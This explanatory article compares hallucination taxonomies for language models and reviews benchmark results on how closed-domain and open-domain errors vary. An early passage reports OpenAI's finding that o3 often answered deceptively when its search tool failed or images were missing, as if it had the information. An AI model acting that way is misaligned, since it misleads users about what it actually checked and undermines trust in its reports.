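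Access to search can create a new problem, because a model may respond deceptively when the search tool fails. When OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return errors, o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI reports these results under "deception", although it describes earlier models as having hallucinated answers in such situations.

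Later reports also show improvement, but they use different measures. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, cites OpenAI's documentation for average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when it could browse. According to The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

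OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on conversations that users flagged for factual errors. It reports how often a model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in normal use. The comparison may also favour Astra if many of the flagged errors were Sol's. The hallucination section doesn't give separate results with and without browsing.

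The hallucination sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards don't use the terms "closed-domain" and "open-domain". Both sections cover factual errors, which would mostly have counted as open-domain hallucinations under OpenAI's 2023 taxonomy, although the distinction is less clear when the model can browse, because browsing gives it texts to work from. Neither section has a separate score for how well the model keeps to a supplied text.

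Outside researchers have questioned how much OpenAI reveals about its tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note in the launch post that each score was the maximum at any effort level, so the scores may be better than a user would get at a typical setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI does not always explain the evaluations properly in the system card.

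Users' experience may also differ from the test results. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers were seeing more hallucinations, despite the model's strong benchmark scores. Such feedback is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it covers tasks that OpenAI's tests may leave out.

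## How does the split relate to intrinsic/extrinsic and faithfulness/factuality?

Many researchers sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, or into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" both originally described errors in handling a supplied text, so under those definitions both are closed-domain in OpenAI's taxonomy. Some recent papers use the terms in a way that roughly matches OpenAI's split, with "intrinsic" meaning closed-domain and "extrinsic" meaning open-domain.

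### The original meaning of intrinsic and extrinsic

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, written by four models and by the journalists. Trained annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. They labelled a stretch intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic if it added something that a reader could not infer from the article.

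One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it recombines a name and an office from the article. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because that name is not in the article. Some summaries, including the journalist's own, gave the year of the election as 2016. This was correct, but it was still an extrinsic hallucination because the article didn't mention the year.

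Hallucinations appeared in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept the correct ones if they improved the summary.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms slightly differently. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not cover, contains an extrinsic one.

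The same error can be intrinsic under one version and extrinsic under the other. "Nigel Goldsmith" contradicts an article about Zac Goldsmith, so it would be intrinsic for Ji and colleagues but is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues. The claim about Khan could be extrinsic for Ji and colleagues but intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, since nothing in the article confirms or contradicts that he had been mayor.

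Both versions of the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction compare the output with a source, so they don't cover a wrong answer to a question asked without one, which is the standard case of open-domain hallucination. OpenAI's closed-domain definition, which includes "extra information that was not in that context", is closest to "extrinsic". Treating "closed-domain" as "intrinsic" would leave out OpenAI's own example, a summary with a detail that the article lacks.

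Ji and colleagues mention one field, question answering, where the source can be world knowledge. They write that research in this field mainly studied intrinsic hallucination in that sense. In their example, a user asks about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the model describes it as an index of 30 stock indexes, when it tracks 30 companies. OpenAI would call this error open-domain, but Ji and colleagues label it intrinsic.

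### Faithfulness and factuality

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality is closer to OpenAI's. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the supplied source, and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. They note that other researchers had judged factuality against the source instead, which makes the two terms interchangeable.

Ji and colleagues treat hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness. Huang et al. also count failures of factuality as hallucinations, because people now ask chatbots questions without supplying a source. Their factuality hallucinations include claims that contradict known facts, such as Edison inventing the telephone, and fabrications, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" during the building of the Eiffel Tower. Factuality hallucination is a broader category than OpenAI's open-domain type because it also covers claims that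 nobody can verify.

Their faithfulness hallucinations are also broader than the closed-domain type. In one example that fits the closed-domain type well, a text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary moves it to the region's mountain ranges. But the category also includes a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish. The answer, Paris, is true, but the model did the wrong task. The category also includes an algebra solution that reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

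### How "extrinsic" changed its meaning

Once models were answering questions from memory, some researchers began to use "extrinsic" for errors in those answers. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) distinguishes in-context hallucination, where the output conflicts with the supplied text, from extrinsic hallucination, where the output is not grounded in the training data. Searching the training data for every answer is impractical, so Weng treats the training data as a proxy for world knowledge. In practice, this means checking whether outside sources support the answer, which makes Weng's extrinsic type close to OpenAI's open-domain one.

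*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, also defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data, but separates it from factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and after the 2024 Games a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong, but *HalluLens* doesn't count the answer as a hallucination because it matches the training data. Under OpenAI's definition, a confident answer of Tokyo would be an open-domain hallucination. *HalluLens* also widens "intrinsic" to include content that the input does not support, so the term now covers much of what "extrinsic" used to mean.

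OpenAI's researchers have adopted the newer vocabulary. *Why language models hallucinate* describes intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the user's prompt and extrinsic ones as contradicting "the training data or external reality". Training data and external reality can differ. If the training data contained no errors, every factual error would also be ungrounded in that data. But real training data does contain errors, and when a model repeats one, its claim is false but still grounded in the data.

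A statement can also be true but missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that has no separate notion of truth. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Ridder and Schilling's definition of open-domain hallucination does not depend on truth either.

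Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, comes closest to the common equation of closed-domain with intrinsic hallucination and open-domain with extrinsic. Cossio links intrinsic hallucination with faithfulness and extrinsic hallucination with factuality, and describes the extrinsic type as "inconsistent with training data or reality". But Cossio also keeps the older definition of extrinsic hallucination, as output that the context can neither support nor refute, and reuses the example of a summary that adds a claim about Chinese vaccine trials. The equation fails even in this taxonomy, because the added claim is an extrinsic hallucination for Cossio and a closed-domain one for OpenAI.

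The table gives the nearest OpenAI type for each term. "Closed-domain" applies only if the task limited the model to the supplied text.

| Term | What it covers | Nearest OpenAI type |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (Maynez and colleagues) | Misrepresents material in the source | Closed-domain, if a distortion counts as "extra information" |
| Extrinsic (Maynez and colleagues) | Adds material that a reader cannot infer from the source | Closed-domain |
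| Intrinsic (Ji and colleagues) | Contradicts the source | Closed-domain, on the same condition; open-domain if the source is world knowledge |
| Extrinsic (Ji and colleagues) | Makes a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts | Closed-domain |
| Faithfulness hallucination (Huang et al.) | Departs from the context or the instructions, or contradicts itself | Closed-domain for the context; no clear match for the rest |
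| Factuality hallucination (Huang et al.) | Contradicts the facts, or makes a claim that nobody can verify | Open-domain, if the claim is false and confident |
| In-context (Weng) | Conflicts with the supplied text | Closed-domain |
| Extrinsic (Weng) | Has no grounding in the training data, with world knowledge as the practical test | Open-domain |
| Intrinsic (Bang and colleagues) | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Closed-domain |
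| Extrinsic (Bang and colleagues) | Is inconsistent with the training data | Open-domain, except where the data is wrong, outdated or incomplete |
| Intrinsic (OpenAI, 2025) | Contradicts the prompt | Closed-domain in part |
| Extrinsic (OpenAI, 2025) | Contradicts the training data or reality | Open-domain |
| Extrinsic (Cossio) | Is inconsistent with the training data or reality | Open-domain, but some examples are closed-domain |
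| Open-domain (Ridder and Schilling) | Has no grounding in what the model learned | Open-domain, except where the model learned a falsehood or guessed a truth |

The change in meaning affects how researchers classify tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues and classifies RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with the hallucinated words marked, as a test of intrinsic hallucination. Yet two of RAGTruth's labels mark "baseless information", which would be extrinsic in the original sense. A reader comparing an "extrinsic" rate from 2020 with one from 2026 may be comparing invented details in summaries with wrong answers to trivia questions.

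### Cases that OpenAI's split handles badly

A summary can contradict its article without seeming to add information. In the invented article about the Mill Street pool, Councillor Jane Reed opposed the closure. A summary saying that she supported it uses only people and events from the article. OpenAI's definition covers this error if read broadly, because the article does not contain that claim. Read narrowly, the definition covers additions but not distortions. OpenAI has not published how its evaluators treated such cases.

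A narrow reading that counts only added information would leave out most of the errors that better models make. *HALoGEN* includes a check of 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the stronger models it covers. In 83% of them the model had misread or garbled the article, and in 17% it had introduced an outside fact. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had found mostly added information. Their models may have learned to add material because their example summaries were journalists' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks.

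When a system uses retrieval, a single answer can mix sentences that need different checks. Many such systems search a collection of documents, put the most relevant passages in the prompt and let the model answer from them. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and who designed it. The retrieved page gives only the date, and the model supplies the wrong designer from memory. This is a closed-domain hallucination if the system told the model to use only the page. Otherwise it is better treated as open-domain, and the date needs to be checked against the page and the designer against other sources.

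Ridder and Schilling separated the two sources of knowledge by writing questions about facts that appeared on Wikipedia after 22 February 2024, too late for the models they tested to have learned them. They asked each question once with a passage that contained the answer and once with unrelated text, so they could control whether the model had the information. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in about 21% of its sentences and Mistral-7B in about 10%. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and for LLaMA-2-7B it was around 16% with one template and 32–40% with another. The method works only for recent facts, while people usually ask about a mixture of things the model knows and things it doesn't.

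The context may also be false. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the document puts the Games, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, like the sentence about Aldrin in the Apollo example. But the user might ask where the Games actually took place, and the model might answer "Mars" because a search tool retrieved that document. Closed-domain hallucinations add information that isn't in the context, and open-domain ones don't rely on a supplied text, so this false answer would count as neither. Bang and colleagues suggest deciding for each application whether following the source or getting the facts right matters more. A model could often do both by reporting the document's claim and pointing out that it is wrong.

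Reasoning errors fit the split no better. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. OpenAI calls this error intrinsic because the answer contradicts the prompt. In the 2023 taxonomy it is probably open-domain, since the model made a false claim without being told to keep to a document. However, the question contains everything needed to check the answer, so the model needs a reliable way to count rather than more facts.

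### Two types or eleven?

Some researchers have responded to cases like these with more categories. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, propose 11 and train models to detect them. Seven concern faithfulness:

- doing the wrong type of task
- missing a requirement such as length or format
- contradicting the input
- adding baseless information
- leaving out necessary information
- contradicting oneself
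- writing incoherently or repetitively

The other four concern factuality: getting a single fact wrong, drawing a wrong inference from several facts, inventing an entity, and inventing a claim about a real one.

"Baseless information" is nearly the same as OpenAI's closed-domain type, and Xu and colleagues likewise exempt tasks that call for new information. In their example, a user asks for corrections to a sentence about a dog barking at its foe, and the model adds that the foe is a squirrel on a branch. Separate labels for contradiction and omission would help a developer find out why summaries are going wrong. For example, training that discourages additions would not fix a summary that leaves out Reed's opposition to closing the pool.

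The finer labels are harder to apply. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert errors of chosen types into correct answers, and two annotators then checked a sample. Only about two-thirds of the examples met the criteria without editing, and the annotators agreed about 81% of the time. The largest detection model often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output. The scheme also counts repetition and ignored word limits as hallucinations, though these faults need not involve making anything up.

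The results also give a reason to keep OpenAI's division. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.8 for baseless information and 71.4 for contradictions of the input, but only 35.9 for single wrong facts and 26.9 for wrong inferences. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of background knowledge. The two types therefore need different checks, as OpenAI's separate training methods for GPT-4 also suggest.

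The contrast is imperfect, because the detector scored 81.5 on invented entities, which are also errors about the world. The invented entities may have been unusually easy to spot. For example, one answer attributed the colour of tropical seas to an underwater crystal network called the "Sapphire Lattice".

Bang and colleagues instead argue for a unified scheme in which hallucination means inconsistency with the input or the training data, and factual accuracy is a separate problem. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. A model that invents an answer should abstain, while a model with outdated knowledge needs newer information. Like Ridder and Schilling's definition, the scheme is hard to apply when the training data is unpublished. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

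Users may also care little about the distinction. Xu and colleagues give "Barcelona" as a wrong answer to the question of where Lionel Messi plays now. Under the unified scheme, this answer would not be a hallucination if it matched the model's training data, but it would still mislead the user. OpenAI's two types are probably more useful for reporting how far people can rely on a model, as long as the closed-domain type explicitly includes contradictions. The training data matters more when looking for the cause of an error.

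### Do the two types vary together?

One score might be enough if models that kept to a supplied text also gave accurate answers from memory. Evidence from older models partly suggests that they do. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. The scores that *HALoGEN* gives for 14 models yield a rank correlation of about 0.93 between summarization and simplification, which both supply a text, and about 0.73 between summarization and writing biographies from memory. Those scores also penalize a model for declining to answer. The second correlation is about 0.80 when calculated using only the share of claims that were hallucinated.

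However, much of this agreement comes from weak models that did badly at everything. Nine of the 14 models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on summarization but between 0.43 and 0.83 on biographies. Among these competent summarizers, the summarization score was a poor predictor of how a model would do without a source.

Newer models show a weaker relationship. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models available in late 2025. Models had to answer only from a supplied document in one test and answer short factual questions without tools in another. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.28.

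This is partly because the factual test counts right answers, so a model loses marks for abstaining. Ranking the models by their share of wrong answers instead, which is closer to OpenAI's definition, raises the correlation to about 0.43. With only 15 models, chance could produce either figure. The choice of questions may also have mattered, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five other models had all got wrong.

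Individual models still differ too much for one score to replace the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with a document and 30.7% from memory, while o3 scored 36.2% with a document and 57.1% from memory. GPT-5 scored 69.6% with a document, nearly double o3's score, but was slightly less accurate from memory, at 55.8%. It gave fewer wrong answers from memory than o3, about 31% against 41%, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

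Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which models could search the web, and the models ranked in yet another order. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test, while GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% and 67.9%. The two tests used different questions, so the differences don't measure how much search helped. But the results suggest that neither a closed-domain score nor a memory-test score reliably predicts how a model will perform when it has to find its own sources.
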